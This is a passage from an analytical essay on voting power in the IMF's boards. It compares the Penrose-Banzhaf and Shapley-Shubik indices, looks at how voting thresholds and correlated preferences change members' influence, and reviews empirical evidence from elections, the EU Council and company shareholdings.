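A higher threshold makes it harder to pass proposals. About half of all coalitions can pass a proposal under a simple majority, but only 26.2 percent can at a threshold of 58 percent and 23.3 percent at 59 percent. *Efficiency of Fairness in Voting Systems* (Turnovec, 2009) treats this as a general trade-off between a fair distribution of power and a body's ability to act.

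At a required majority of 58 percent, members' influence closely matches their votes, but their power to block proposals is still very uneven. If the United States votes yes, a proposal needs another 41.5 percent of all votes, which is just under half of the other members' votes. If it votes no, the proposal needs almost 70 percent of theirs. If the other members vote by coin toss, the normal approximation implies that proposals pass about 51 percent of the time with US support and 1 percent of the time without it. The United States could thus block about 96 percent of the proposals that pass.

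The result also depends on the choice of index. Petróczy left out the Shapley-Shubik index because Leech had found that it understates the power of the largest shareholder in companies with many small ones. In Kurz's calculations for 2015, the Shapley-Shubik index of the United States is 19.5 percent at a threshold of 50 percent and 18.9 percent at a threshold of 85 percent. By that index, the threshold hardly affects the US share of influence, so there is much less reason to look for an optimal threshold.

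The IMF's thresholds are part of its Articles of Agreement, and an amendment needs the acceptance of three fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States could therefore block a new threshold as easily as a new division of quotas. Petróczy argues that thresholds are easier to change than votes, which depend on members' financial contributions. This may still be true of many other committees.

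Leech tried the opposite remedy and adjusted the votes to fit the threshold. His method starts with a guess $w$ for the members' vote shares, calculates their normalised indices $\beta(w)$ and compares them with the desired distribution of influence $d$. Members with too little influence get more votes and those with too much get fewer:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \lambda\,\big(d - \beta(w)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. Repeating this brings the indices closer and closer to $d$.

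Leech took the actual vote shares of 1999 as the desired distribution of influence, so the United States was to have 17.55 percent. To have that much influence, it would need 14.06 percent of the votes under a simple majority and 69.78 percent under an 85 percent majority. No single division of votes can therefore suit both kinds of decision, and with 69.78 percent the United States could decide every ordinary question alone. This seems a good reason not to use the normalised index as a target at high thresholds.

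### Does the 85 percent rule serve the United States?

Leech concluded that the IMF should take all decisions by simple majority, and that the United States should support this if it wants more influence. In his view, the 85 percent rule gives the country little power beyond its veto. Under simple majority with the 1999 votes, the United States would have lost that veto, but it could have blocked 76 percent of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, compared with 17 percent for Japan. It could also have secured the passage of 76 percent of those that would otherwise have failed.

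John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations to create the Fund, had made a similar argument in 1943. The Americans wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions, which would have given them a veto with their 33 percent of the votes. Keynes told the House of Lords that gold-producing countries might use the same rule to stop the United States from changing the gold value of the dollar. He also wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased the power to prevent them.

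His point about other countries' vetoes still holds. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy together have 16.4 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision that requires an 85 percent majority. China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa have 14.15 percent and fall just short, but adding Indonesia would bring them to 15.1 percent.

One reply to Leech is that a veto may be what the largest member wants. A country that likes the present rules has more to lose from an unwelcome change than to gain from a welcome one. The United States has behaved as if it valued its veto, which the rise in the threshold from 80 to 85 percent was meant to preserve. More recently, the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, a briefing on the quota increase awaiting congressional approval, noted that the United States would retain its veto.

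By Leech's figures for the votes of 1999, a proposal under a simple majority passes 88 percent of the time if the United States supports it and 12 percent of the time if it does not. An 85 percent majority gives the United States a veto, but practically nothing passes whether it supports a proposal or not. If the United States supports half of all proposals, it is therefore better off under a simple majority unless an unwelcome decision harms it more than about 7.5 times as much as a welcome one benefits it.

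For most decisions, a veto does not seem worth that sacrifice to the United States, though it may be for a decision that could permanently reduce the country's votes. But a threshold of 60 percent would already provide most of the protection, since proposals would pass 44 percent of the time with US support and 0.4 percent of the time without it. The United States would be better off with 85 percent than with 60 only if an unwelcome decision harmed it about 120 times as much as a welcome one benefited it.

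These estimates still assume that the other members vote independently and that each is equally likely to vote yes or no. This is the weakest part of Leech's case, because under that assumption the Fund would almost never have changed its quotas, yet it has done so repeatedly. Governments negotiate such decisions for years and usually vote only once most of them agree. If nearly all the other members already support a decision the United States wants, the 85 percent rule rarely prevents it, and the United States can still veto decisions it opposes.

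## What happens when members' preferences are correlated

Governments that bargain for years before they vote do not vote independently of one another. In the earlier committee with one large member and 100 small ones, dropping the assumption of independence cut the large member's chance of being decisive from about 99 percent to just under 25 percent. Adding more small members does not close this gap.

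If the large member has 20 percent of the votes and the threshold is 50 percent, the large member is decisive when the small members' yes votes make up at least 30 but less than 50 percent of all votes. The small members hold the other 80 percent, so this happens when between 37.5 percent (30/80) and 62.5 percent (50/80) of them vote yes.

If $n$ small members each vote by tossing a fair coin, the share voting yes averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. That is 5 points for 100 members and half a point for 10,000. The large member is decisive when the share is within 12.5 points of 50 percent, however many small members there are, so with enough of them it is almost certain to be decisive.

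Now suppose that all small members share the same yes rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. With very many small members, the share of them voting yes is practically equal to this rate, which lies between 37.5 and 62.5 percent a quarter of the time. In general, a large member with a share $w$ of the votes, up to one half, is decisive with probability $w/(1-w)$.

Petróczy calculated the indices for 50 to 300 small members. Her Penrose-Banzhaf values are normalised, so the table adds the actual chance of being decisive when votes are independent. The Shapley-Shubik index is itself the chance of being decisive with a common yes rate. All values are percentages:

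| Small members | Large member decisive, independent votes | Large member, normalised Penrose-Banzhaf | Large member, Shapley-Shubik | One small member decisive, independent votes | One small member, Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.5 | 47.67 | 25.49 | 2.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 98.8 | 74.40 | 24.75 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 99.7 | 91.11 | 24.50 | 0.065 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 99.96 | 97.74 | 24.88 | 0.012 | 0.38 |
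| 250 | 99.99 | 99.59 | 25.10 | 0.0017 | 0.30 |
| 300 | over 99.99 | 99.89 | 24.92 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |

The large member's normalised index more than doubles from the first row to the last, although its chance of being decisive was already 93.5 percent with 50 small members. The increase comes almost entirely from the small members' loss of influence. When they split nearly evenly, the large member decides the outcome and no single small member's vote can change it.

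A common yes rate gives the small members more influence if there are at least 100 of them. With 300, each is decisive in about 4 votes in a million if members vote independently, but in 2,500 in a million with a common rate. Correlation therefore usually lowers everyone's influence in smaller committees, but not in every committee.

### Independence and homogeneity

Straffin called the assumption that members have separate yes rates *independence* and the assumption that they share a common rate *homogeneity*. Members can fit the homogeneity assumption even if they form their views separately. Suppose the committee is choosing how much to spend, and each member's preferred amount is an independent random draw. Everyone who wants to spend more than some level votes for an increase. If 70 percent of possible preferred amounts lie above that level, each member votes yes with probability 0.7.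 The votes are correlated because all members respond to the same proposal, even though their preferred amounts are independent.

*Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, by Petróczy and László Csató, cites a 2018 result by Kurz and others for choices along such a line. In their model, opinions are correlated within each country but independent between countries, and a country's chance of casting the decisive vote approaches its Shapley-Shubik index. Petróczy and Csató use that index for the EU Council partly for this reason and partly because they think support from some governments makes support from others more likely.

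Petróczy instead chose the Penrose-Banzhaf index for the IMF's Board of Governors. But governments also consult each other before IMF votes, so the argument used for the EU Council seems to apply there too.

### Drawing rankings from an urn

With three or more options, a single yes rate is no longer enough, because each member has a whole ranking. Kurz and colleagues use an urn model that Eggenberger and Pólya published in 1923 and that Berg first applied to voting in 1985. For three options, it works like this:

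1. Put six slips of paper in an urn, one for each possible ranking.
2. Let the first member draw a slip and adopt its ranking.
3. Return the slip together with $\alpha$ extra copies of it.
4. Let the next member draw from the fuller urn, and continue until every member has a ranking.

With no extra copies, every member draws from the same six slips, which is impartial culture. Adding one extra copy after each draw gives impartial anonymous culture. If the first member draws abc, the urn then contains seven slips, two of which are abc. The second member draws abc with probability 2/7 rather than 1/6, and if it does, the third member's chance of drawing abc is 3/8. The order in which members draw doesn't affect the probability of any profile, so no member has a special role.

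One can also set $\alpha = -1$, so that a slip does not go back into the urn and no two members can have the same ranking. Positive values make members more alike. In general, two members have the same ranking with probability

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{m!+\alpha} = c + (1-c)\frac{1}{m!}, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha}{m!+\alpha}.$$

The second member behaves as if copying the first with probability $c$ and otherwise choosing at random. With one extra copy, $c$ is 1/3 for two options, 1/7 for three, 1/25 for four and 1/121 for five. Impartial anonymous culture therefore implies considerable agreement in yes-or-no votes, but is very close to independence when members rank five options.

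The IMF's Executive Board has 24 directors. With three candidates, there are 118,755 possible combinations of how many directors hold each ranking. Impartial anonymous culture treats these combinations as equally likely, so all 24 directors agree on the full ranking in about one in 20,000 elections. Under impartial culture, they would all agree in about one in 800 million billion elections.

### Why correlation usually lowers influence

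A member can usually change the result only if the others disagree with each other. In the committee with 6, 5 and 3 votes, member 1 decides a plurality election whenever members 2 and 3 have different favourites. With three options, this has probability 2/3 under impartial culture. With one extra copy, there is a 1/7 chance that one of them has copied the other, which leaves $6/7 \cdot 2/3 = 4/7$. For any number of options and copies, member 1's influence is

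$$I_1 = \frac{m!}{m!+\alpha}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

It takes 6 extra copies to halve this influence with three options and 120 with five. Kurz and colleagues calculated the following values for all three members with one extra copy:

| Rule | Three options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.571, 0.393, 0.393 | 0.720, 0.369, 0.369 | 0.793, 0.320, 0.320 |
| Runoff | 0.482, 0.482, 0.429 | 0.563, 0.563, 0.480 | 0.596, 0.596, 0.496 |
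| Borda | 0.616, 0.554, 0.304 | 0.723, 0.614, 0.347 | 0.760, 0.644, 0.381 |
| Copeland | 0.473, 0.473, 0.473 | 0.562, 0.562, 0.562 | 0.605, 0.605, 0.605 |

Nearly all of these values are lower than under impartial culture. Under Borda with three options, for instance, the profile bca, abc, cba gave the members seven swings in total, but its probability falls from 1/216 to 1/336 because all three rankings differ. The probability of any profile in which all members have the same ranking rises almost fourfold, from 1/216 to 1/56, but such a profile gives them few swings.

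The only exception is plurality with five options, where the influence of members 2 and 3 rises from 0.3200 to 0.3203. Member 2 can change the winner in two ways. If it shares member 3's favourite while member 1 has another, any change of favourite breaks up the majority formed by members 2 and 3. This case becomes slightly more common, and its contribution to the index rises from 0.1600 to 0.1626. Member 2 can also create such a majority by switching to member 3's favourite. This case becomes less common, but its contribution falls by a smaller amount, from 0.1600 to 0.1577.

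With three options, one extra copy produces much more correlation, and both contributions fall because all three members agree more often. Adding enough copies has the same effect with five options.

### The IMF's Executive Board with correlated preferences

Kurz and colleagues repeated their simulation of the Managing Director's election with one extra copy. Under plurality with the votes after the reform, the United States' influence is 0.352, half of its 0.703 under impartial culture. Japan's falls from 0.199 to 0.112. The table shows the effect of the reform on ten directors, with the percentage changes calculated from the published values:

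| Director | Influence before | Influence after | Change (%) | Change under impartial culture (%) | Change in vote share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3583 | 0.3516 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Japan | 0.1139 | 0.1124 | −1.3 | none measurable | −1.4 |
| China | 0.0684 | 0.1110 | +62.3 | +61.8 | +59.7 |
| Netherlands' group | 0.1203 | 0.0986 | −18.0 | −16.1 | −17.5 |
| Germany | 0.1057 | 0.0964 | −8.8 | −7.1 | −8.4 |
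| Italy's group | 0.0761 | 0.0745 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Brazil's group | 0.0466 | 0.0549 | +17.8 | +18.9 | +17.2 |
| Switzerland's group | 0.0525 | 0.0516 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.0500 | 0.0358 | −28.4 | −27.2 | −28.2 |
| Argentina's group | 0.0326 | 0.0282 | −13.5 | −12.3 | −13.6 |

The United States loses so much influence because the votes of the other 23 directors less often leave the candidates close together. The standard deviation of the gap between two candidates in those votes rises from about 15 to about 29 percentage points, while the United States can add only 16.47 points to either one.

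Correlation also reduces the United States' advantage over the other directors. The United States has about 16 percent more influence per vote than Japan, compared with about 32 percent more under impartial culture. Its share of total influence falls from 20.6 to 18.9 percent, closer to its share of the votes.

China's gain and Saudi Arabia's loss are almost the same under either assumption. Japan seemed unaffected by the reform under impartial culture, but when preferences are correlated its influence falls by 1.3 percent, about as much as its vote share. The groups led by Italy and Switzerland lose more than twice the percentage of influence they lost under impartial culture, and these losses are also close to their losses of vote share.

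Under impartial culture, the reform raised the influence attached to each percentage point of the vote by a little over 1 percent, which offset Japan's loss. With one extra copy, Japan's influence per point is about 0.0183 both before and after the reform. This is probably because near-ties then depend mostly on the candidates' general popularity, which the reform did not affect, and less on exactly how votes are divided between the United States and the other members.

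Kurz and colleagues give no margin of error for the results with correlated preferences. If they used 50 million draws, as Mayer and Napel did, the margin would be about 0.00014 for the 0.0015 fall in Japan's influence and 0.0001 for the 0.0009 fall in the influence of Switzerland's group. Rounding could add up to 0.0001 to each. Both falls would then be real, but the figures would not be precise enough to show whether these directors lost slightly more or less influence than vote share.

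Most comparisons between voting rules still hold when members' preferences are correlated. Every director except the United States still has the most influence under a runoff. The choice of rule also still matters more than the reform for most directors, though their number falls from 20 to 19 because this is no longer true of Argentina's group.

Correlation changes the ranking of the rules for the United States. Plurality gave it the most influence under impartial culture but now gives it the least, at 0.352 compared with 0.362 under a runoff and 0.365 under Copeland. The other directors already had the least influence under plurality. They matter mainly when the leading candidates are almost level, and with correlated preferences the same is probably true of the United States, because its votes are no longer enough to close a typical gap. The earlier finding that the United States should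 prefer plurality therefore depends on the assumption that members' preferences are independent.

Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur’s parametrisation*, simulated all yes-or-no voting games with up to six members. They found that when votes are positively correlated, both classical indices, Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik, tend to overstate how often a member is decisive. The Shapley-Shubik index is more accurate in most cases, including the EU Council.

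However, their simulations of all possible games cover only six members, so they cannot show what happens in a committee with hundreds of small members. In the earlier example with 300, the Penrose-Banzhaf index greatly *understates* a small member's chance of being decisive if votes follow a common yes rate.

### Correlation within groups

The urn model makes every pair of members equally similar, but real committees contain groups whose members are more like each other than like outsiders. Straffin proposed *partial homogeneity*, in which members of the same group share a yes rate and different groups have separate rates. His example was the procedure for amending Canada's constitution, where the four Atlantic provinces might share an outlook while Quebec and British Columbia each had their own.

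Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, worked out what this means for simple majority voting among $N$ equal voters. If all votes are independent, a voter is decisive with probability of about $0.8/\sqrt{N}$. If all voters share one yes rate, the probability is $1/N$. Their results for groups lie in between. For 1,000 voters, they imply roughly these values:

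| How the voters are grouped | Chance that a voter is decisive (%) |
|---|---|
| All independent | 2.5 |
| Groups of ten | 1.3 |
| Three equal groups | 0.23 |
| One group | 0.10 |

Groups of ten only halve a voter's chance of being decisive, even in an electorate of a million, because the many groups still vote independently and their differences largely cancel out. With three large groups, far less cancels out, so quadrupling the electorate cuts a voter's chance to a quarter rather than a half. If one group contains more than half of the voters, how the rest are grouped doesn't affect anyone's chance of being decisive.

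Members may also agree to vote as a block. In a committee of five members with one vote each and a simple majority rule, each member is decisive when the other four split evenly, which has probability 3/8. If two members form a block, the block is decisive with probability 3/4, while each outsider's probability falls to 1/4. If the block votes yes only when both of its members agree, each member determines the block's vote when the other favors yes, which happens half of the time. Each is therefore decisive with probability $3/4 \cdot 1/2 = 3/8$, the same as without the block, and the two gain relative to the outsiders only because the outsiders are decisive less often.

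Owen included such groups in power indices in 1977, calling them *a priori unions*. His approach first treats each union as a single player, then divides the union's power among its members according to what they could achieve with the help of other unions. This seems to suit the Executive Board, where 17 of the 24 directors in the simulation represented groups of countries.

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) applies the idea to the IMF as of March 2025. It starts from Dan Felsenthal's index, which counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, treats these as equally likely and divides power equally within each. The reasoning is that members prefer to share the rewards of winning with as few others as possible.

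In the Board of Governors, a simple majority requires at least nine countries, and only 77 of the 188 countries in the analysis belong to any winning coalition of nine. The other 111 have an index of zero. The United States, Japan, China and Germany belong to all of these coalitions, so each gets one ninth of the power, although the United States has about three times as many votes as Germany.

For the Executive Board, they report that seven directors are enough for a majority and that only 38 countries have any power. Guatemala gets 2.1 percent of the power with about 0.1 percent of the votes, while Italy gets 1.2 percent with 3 percent of the votes. They calculate that the group of Spain, Mexico and Guatemala is in every smallest winning coalition, but Italy's group is in only a quarter of them.

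These Executive Board figures appear to contain an error. The votes listed for the seven largest directors add up to about 2.43 million, or 48 percent of the Fund's 5.04 million votes. The figures leave out Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, but those countries have too few votes to make up the difference. A majority therefore takes at least eight directors, which changes the coalitions that the index counts.

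The index also assumes that winners divide a prize and that only the smallest possible majorities form. Most IMF decisions do not involve dividing a prize, and the IMF's boards usually seek broad agreement.

Petróczy reviews several earlier studies of blocs at the Fund. In 2005, Strand and Rapkin found that the United States would remain dominant if other countries formed most of the regional blocs they examined, but that a united European bloc could match or overtake it. In 2008, Aleskerov and others weighted coalitions by political and economic ties and found that, at a high threshold, the Netherlands' group had more power than the United States. Both results depend on which countries the researchers expected to cooperate, so they are not strictly a priori.

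### Is independence still the right benchmark?

There are infinitely many ways for members' preferences to be correlated but only one way for them to be independent, and the voting rules give no reason to choose any particular correlation. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the urn model mainly to check how robust their results are. Choosing any value of $\alpha$ means assuming a level of agreement that the rules don't determine. This is a good reason to assume independence when designing a constitution, since nobody knows which governments will later agree. Kaniovski and Das also consider the Penrose-Banzhaf measure suitable for that purpose, but prefer the Shapley-Shubik index for analysing a body that already exists.

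Independence also gives "decisive" a clear meaning. If a member's vote is independent of the others', a small increase in its probability of voting yes raises the probability that the proposal passes by that increase multiplied by the member's chance of being decisive. The unsigned 2007 workshop note *Discussion topic* uses this relationship to defend the measure even for members who lean towards yes or no, as long as they vote independently.

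Independence, however, describes actual voting poorly. Kaniovski, in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, says that the evidence, including votes in the US Supreme Court, "overwhelmingly refutes" it. The error is especially large for IMF decisions that require 85 percent of the votes. With the 2015 vote shares, only about one random voting pattern in 426,000 passed a proposal. With a common yes rate and present vote shares, about one in six would pass. The true figure may be higher or lower, but one in six is at least compatible with the Fund's repeated quota changes.

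The results under impartial culture also depend on each vote being close to a fair coin toss. In the example with one large member, suppose every small member votes independently but has a 70 percent chance of voting yes. With enough small members, the share voting yes will almost always be near 70 percent, above the range in which the large member matters. The large member's chance of being decisive then approaches zero, instead of one as it does with fair coin tosses. Treating the yes rate as uncertain avoids this jump.

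For the IMF reform, it makes sense to calculate influence under both assumptions. China gains a lot of influence under either one, so that finding is much safer than Japan's immunity or the United States' preference for plurality. The two assumptions are still not a complete test, because both treat all directors alike and leave out lasting alliances.

Under a more realistic assumption than independence, being decisive may no longer be a good measure of influence. *Discussion topic* gives an example with five members and simple majority voting. Suppose they never split 3 to 2, and all other voting patterns are equally likely. No single member can then change the result, so all five have an index of zero, yet it would be absurd to call them powerless. Success, or how often a member is on the winning side, is no better as a measure, because a member without any votes who always agrees with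 a dictator would be on the winning side every time.

*Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2007) sets out to generalise the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to voters whose preferences are correlated. Any generalisation has to account for why they are correlated. If two directors agree because they have read the same staff report, it is reasonable to change one director's ranking while keeping the other's fixed, as the influence index does. But if one director persuaded the other, a change in the first director's view might have changed both votes, so keeping the second vote fixed leaves out part of the first director's influence. The votes alone do not show which director persuaded the other.

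## Evidence from recorded votes and laboratory experiments

Votes show whether people vote as independently as the Penrose-Banzhaf index assumes, although they do not show who persuaded whom. Public elections are good for testing the assumption because there are thousands of them, with electorates of very different sizes, and independence implies a precise relationship between the size of an electorate and how close its elections are.

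### Election margins and the square-root rule

If $n$ voters choose between two parties by tossing fair coins, the winner's lead averages about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ votes. With a million voters, that is 800 votes, or 0.08 percent of the total. With four million voters, the lead doubles to 1,600 votes but falls to 0.04 percent. Elections in large countries should therefore be much closer in percentage terms than in small ones, and a voter's chance of being decisive, about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, should fall only with the square root of the electorate.

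Penrose used this result to propose voting weights for a world assembly. A citizen affects the assembly's decision only if their vote decides the national election and their country's vote then decides the outcome in the assembly. If no country is dominant, a country's chance of deciding the outcome is roughly proportional to its number of votes. To give all citizens equal power, a country's votes should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population, so a country of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as one of 4 million. Banzhaf used similar reasoning to argue that the US Electoral College favours voters in large states.

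Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this prediction with election results. If $v$ is one party's share of the vote, they fitted the curve

$$\left|v-\tfrac12\right| = c\,n^{\alpha}.$$

Independent voting implies $\alpha=-0.5$, while $\alpha=0$ would mean that the size of the electorate does not affect the margin. Because $c$ is estimated from the data, the test concerns only how margins change with size and does not require real elections to be as close as a series of coin tosses.

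For US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, counted state by state, the best-fitting value of $\alpha$ was −0.16. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore reduces the percentage margin by only about 20 percent, whereas it would halve the margin if votes were independent. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. With independent votes, California's typical margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's, but on the fitted curve it is more than half of Vermont's.

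Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections, leaving out races in which the loser got less than 10 percent of the vote. The exponent was always closer to 0 than to −0.5, and was roughly −0.1 overall. That makes a voter's chance of being decisive proportional to $1/n^{0.9}$. By that estimate, a country with 100 times the population of another should have about 63 times as many votes. Gelman and colleagues considered simple proportionality close enough and easier to explain.

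They also ran a simulation to find out why the prediction fails. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted the results so that the national vote was tied in every election, and shuffled the districts randomly among the states. In the simulation, $\alpha$ was −0.494, almost exactly the value that independence implies. Real margins differ because a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and adding more voters does not cancel out such swings.

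These results are strong evidence against the square-root rule but only indirect evidence about the IMF. They concern millions of citizens, not 24 directors, and cannot show how much influence Japan has on the Executive Board. They do show that the assumption of independent voting can be badly wrong even without alliances, because people respond to the same events. Governments deciding on a loan during a financial crisis may well do the same.

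### Are a priori indices meant to describe real votes?

Felsenthal and Machover answer such criticism by arguing that a priori indices are primarily a tool for designing and judging rules. In 1995, the EU gave its four largest members ten votes each in the Council. The equal votes did not give them equal diplomatic skill or equally convenient opinions, and were not meant to. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, compare this equality of votes to equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal success in court.

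Gelman and colleagues considered the same defence in a reply to other critics. They agree that voting weights should ignore passing political alignments. But the relationship between an electorate's size and its margins looks much the same in every system they studied, so it is not a passing alignment. They think a rule for allocating votes should at least fit such general patterns.

Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, gave a different reason for counting all combinations of votes equally, which is that every voter has the right to choose either way. Gelman and colleagues reply that treating voters equally does not require treating combinations equally. Assuming a common yes rate, for example, also treats all voters alike but makes lopsided results much more likely.

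Gelman and colleagues' criticism seems right when someone uses an index to recommend voting weights. The square-root rule is supposed to give citizens equal chances of affecting decisions, but it won't unless large electorates have much closer elections than small ones. The defence of the indices is stronger for results that follow from the voting rules alone, such as Luxembourg's lack of influence in the original EEC Council.

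Felsenthal and Machover argue that, over the long term, nobody can predict which governments will agree, so treating all voting patterns as equally likely gives the best available estimate of a member's actual power. Evidence from real committees can test this claim.

### Votes and budgets in the EU Council

Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the a priori normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index for the EU Council with three variants that use empirical evidence. Averaged over many issues, the variants came close to the a priori index, which suggests that no fixed group of countries dominated the Council. For individual countries, however, the average differences remained statistically significant. The a priori index thus seems a reasonable first estimate of long-term power in the Council, but not an accurate measure of each country's power.

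Recorded votes alone would be a poor test, because the Council prefers to negotiate until enough governments agree. Suppose a proposal is just short of the required majority, and Sweden agrees to support it in return for an amendment. The remaining opponents see that they have lost and also vote yes. The record then shows a unanimous decision in which no single vote mattered, although Sweden decided the outcome and changed the text.

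Budgets may reveal some of this hidden bargaining. Kauppi and Widgrén studied how the EU divided its spending among member states from 1976 to 2001, using measures of each state's needs and voting power. They attributed at least 60 percent of spending to power politics and the rest to the EU's declared policies. The share explained by power politics could be as high as 90 percent when they used power measures that allow for correlated preferences and cooperation between governments.

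This evidence is about how governments divide money, so it is more relevant to the Shapley-Shubik index's original interpretation, which treats voting power as a claim to a prize, than to influence over ordinary laws. The rise from 60 to 90 percent also needs cautious interpretation, because a measure with more freedom to reflect cooperation can fit the budget better even if voting power is not the cause.

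William Riker also tested whether politicians seek the power that an index measures, by studying deputies who changed party in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954. According to Leech, Riker found no tendency for them to move to parties that gave them more power by the Shapley-Shubik index. But deputies change parties for many reasons, so this does not show that the index misjudged how much power each party had.

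### Company shareholders

Hundreds of companies can be studied as weighted committees with similar rules but very different divisions of votes. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech used the shareholdings of 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986, none of which had a majority owner. His data included every holding above 0.25 percent. He calculated the indices once assuming the remaining shares were in as few hands as possible and once assuming they were spread among infinitely many owners.

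Leech had no voting records to compare with the indices, because large shareholders often put pressure on managers in private and avoid open votes, so he used expert opinion as his standard. In the 1930s, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had concluded from American case studies that about 20 percent of the shares was usually enough to control a company. The London Stock Exchange set the threshold for control at 30 percent. Leech therefore expected the largest shareholder's index to be close to one in almost all companies where that shareholder held more than 30 percent, in many where the holding was between 20 and 30 percent, and in practically none where it was below 15 percent.

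The table shows how many of these shareholders had an index above 0.95. A range means that the two calculations gave different results.

| Largest holding | Companies | Normalised Penrose-Banzhaf above 0.95 | Shapley-Shubik above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 18 | 2–3 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 11–14 | 0 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 4–10 | 0 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0–3 | 0 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

The companies Sun Life and Liberty illustrate the difference between the indices. Sun Life's largest shareholder had 22.2 percent of the shares and the next largest 3.5 percent, while Liberty's two largest had 22.6 percent each. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index gives Sun Life's largest shareholder at least 98 percent of the power, but Liberty's largest only 20 to 23 percent. The corresponding Shapley-Shubik values are 28 and 25 percent, so they hardly reflect the equally large rival at Liberty.

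Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index should be rejected as an empirical measure, and that his results gave no reason to reject the Penrose-Banzhaf index. The first conclusion follows from his criteria, but the second seems generous. Only 29 to 32 of the 49 shareholders with more than 30 percent had a Penrose-Banzhaf index above 0.95, which is not "almost always". Between 20 and 30 percent, at most 10 out of 85 did. Some of these exceptions make sense because there was a large rival shareholder. On the whole, the Penrose-Banzhaf index fits the experts' rules of thumb better than the Shapley-Shubik index does, but not closely.

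The index may also fit the experts' opinions for the wrong reason. It gives Sun Life's largest shareholder control because thousands of small shareholders voting independently would split almost evenly. In practice, many of them do not vote. A shareholder with 22.2 percent of the votes has a majority of those cast whenever the other shareholders who take part hold less than 22.2 percent between them, however they vote. The experts could then be right about control even if small shareholders did not vote independently. This matters for the IMF because governments have far more reason to take part than small shareholders do.

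Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, measured success more directly, by whether the two largest shareholders were represented on the boards of German companies. For the largest shareholder, the plain vote share predicted representation as well as either index. The indices improved predictions for the second-largest, but simple adjustments to the vote share worked just as well. It made little difference which of the two indices he used. When Prigge left out companies with a majority shareholder, none of the measures explained board representation.

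The last result is the most damaging, since a majority shareholder's control is obvious without an index. But it is not a clean test of voting power, because a shareholder can influence a company without a seat on its board, or be represented on the board because of expertise or a business relationship.

### Inferring coalitions at the IMF

Researchers studying the IMF have even less voting behaviour to observe. In 2011, the Executive Board had two candidates for Managing Director, Christine Lagarde and Agustín Carstens, and chose Lagarde by consensus. She was the only candidate in 2016, as Georgieva was in 2019 and 2024. None of these selections produced a vote count to compare with an index.

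In *Actual Voting Power of the IMF Members Based on Their Political-Economic Integration*, Aleskerov, Kalyagin and Pogorelskiy (2008) used countries' regions and their membership of political and economic blocs to infer which were likely to vote together. They calculated each country's power within its group and the group's power on the Board, and multiplied the two. Under a simple majority, the directors' shares of power were fairly close to their vote shares. Under an 85 percent majority, the Netherlands' group came first, whereas the classical Penrose-Banzhaf index puts the United States first.

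A later version by Pogorelskiy (2010), in *Implications of the Quota & Voice Reform of the IMF*, replaced blocs with trade. If $X_{ij}$ is the value of country $i$'s exports to country $j$, its inclination to vote with $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{X_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}X_{ik}},$$

where the sum covers the other members of its group. Averaging these values within a coalition gives the coalition's weight. The group's probability of voting yes is the total weight of all coalitions with a majority of the group's votes, divided by the number of possible coalitions. Single countries, and groups in which one country has a majority, vote yes with probability one half.

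For a simple majority and the vote shares agreed in 2008, Pogorelskiy's results include these, in percent:

| Director | Vote share | Chance of voting yes | Normalised Penrose-Banzhaf | Preference-based index, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.73 | 50.0 | 20.93 | 9.34 |
| Japan | 6.23 | 50.0 | 5.95 | 6.02 |
| Belgium's group | 5.12 | 6.0 | 4.88 | 6.75 |
| Netherlands' group | 4.52 | 4.7 | 4.31 | 5.84 |
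| China | 3.81 | 50.0 | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| Argentina's group | 1.84 | 11.5 | 1.75 | 2.05 |

The United States loses more than half of its share of power, but this probably says little about its real position. Suppose a group's $l$ members all trade equally with one another. Every $p_{ij}$ is then $1/(l-1)$, and since about half of the coalitions have a majority, the group votes yes with probability of about

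$$\frac{1}{2(l-1)}.$$

That is 10 percent for a group of six countries and 2.4 percent for a group of 22. Pogorelskiy's figures are 11.5 percent for Argentina's group, which has six members, and 3.1 and 2.4 percent for the two African groups, which had 43 members between them. These probabilities thus seem to depend mainly on a group's size, not on how close its members' ties are.

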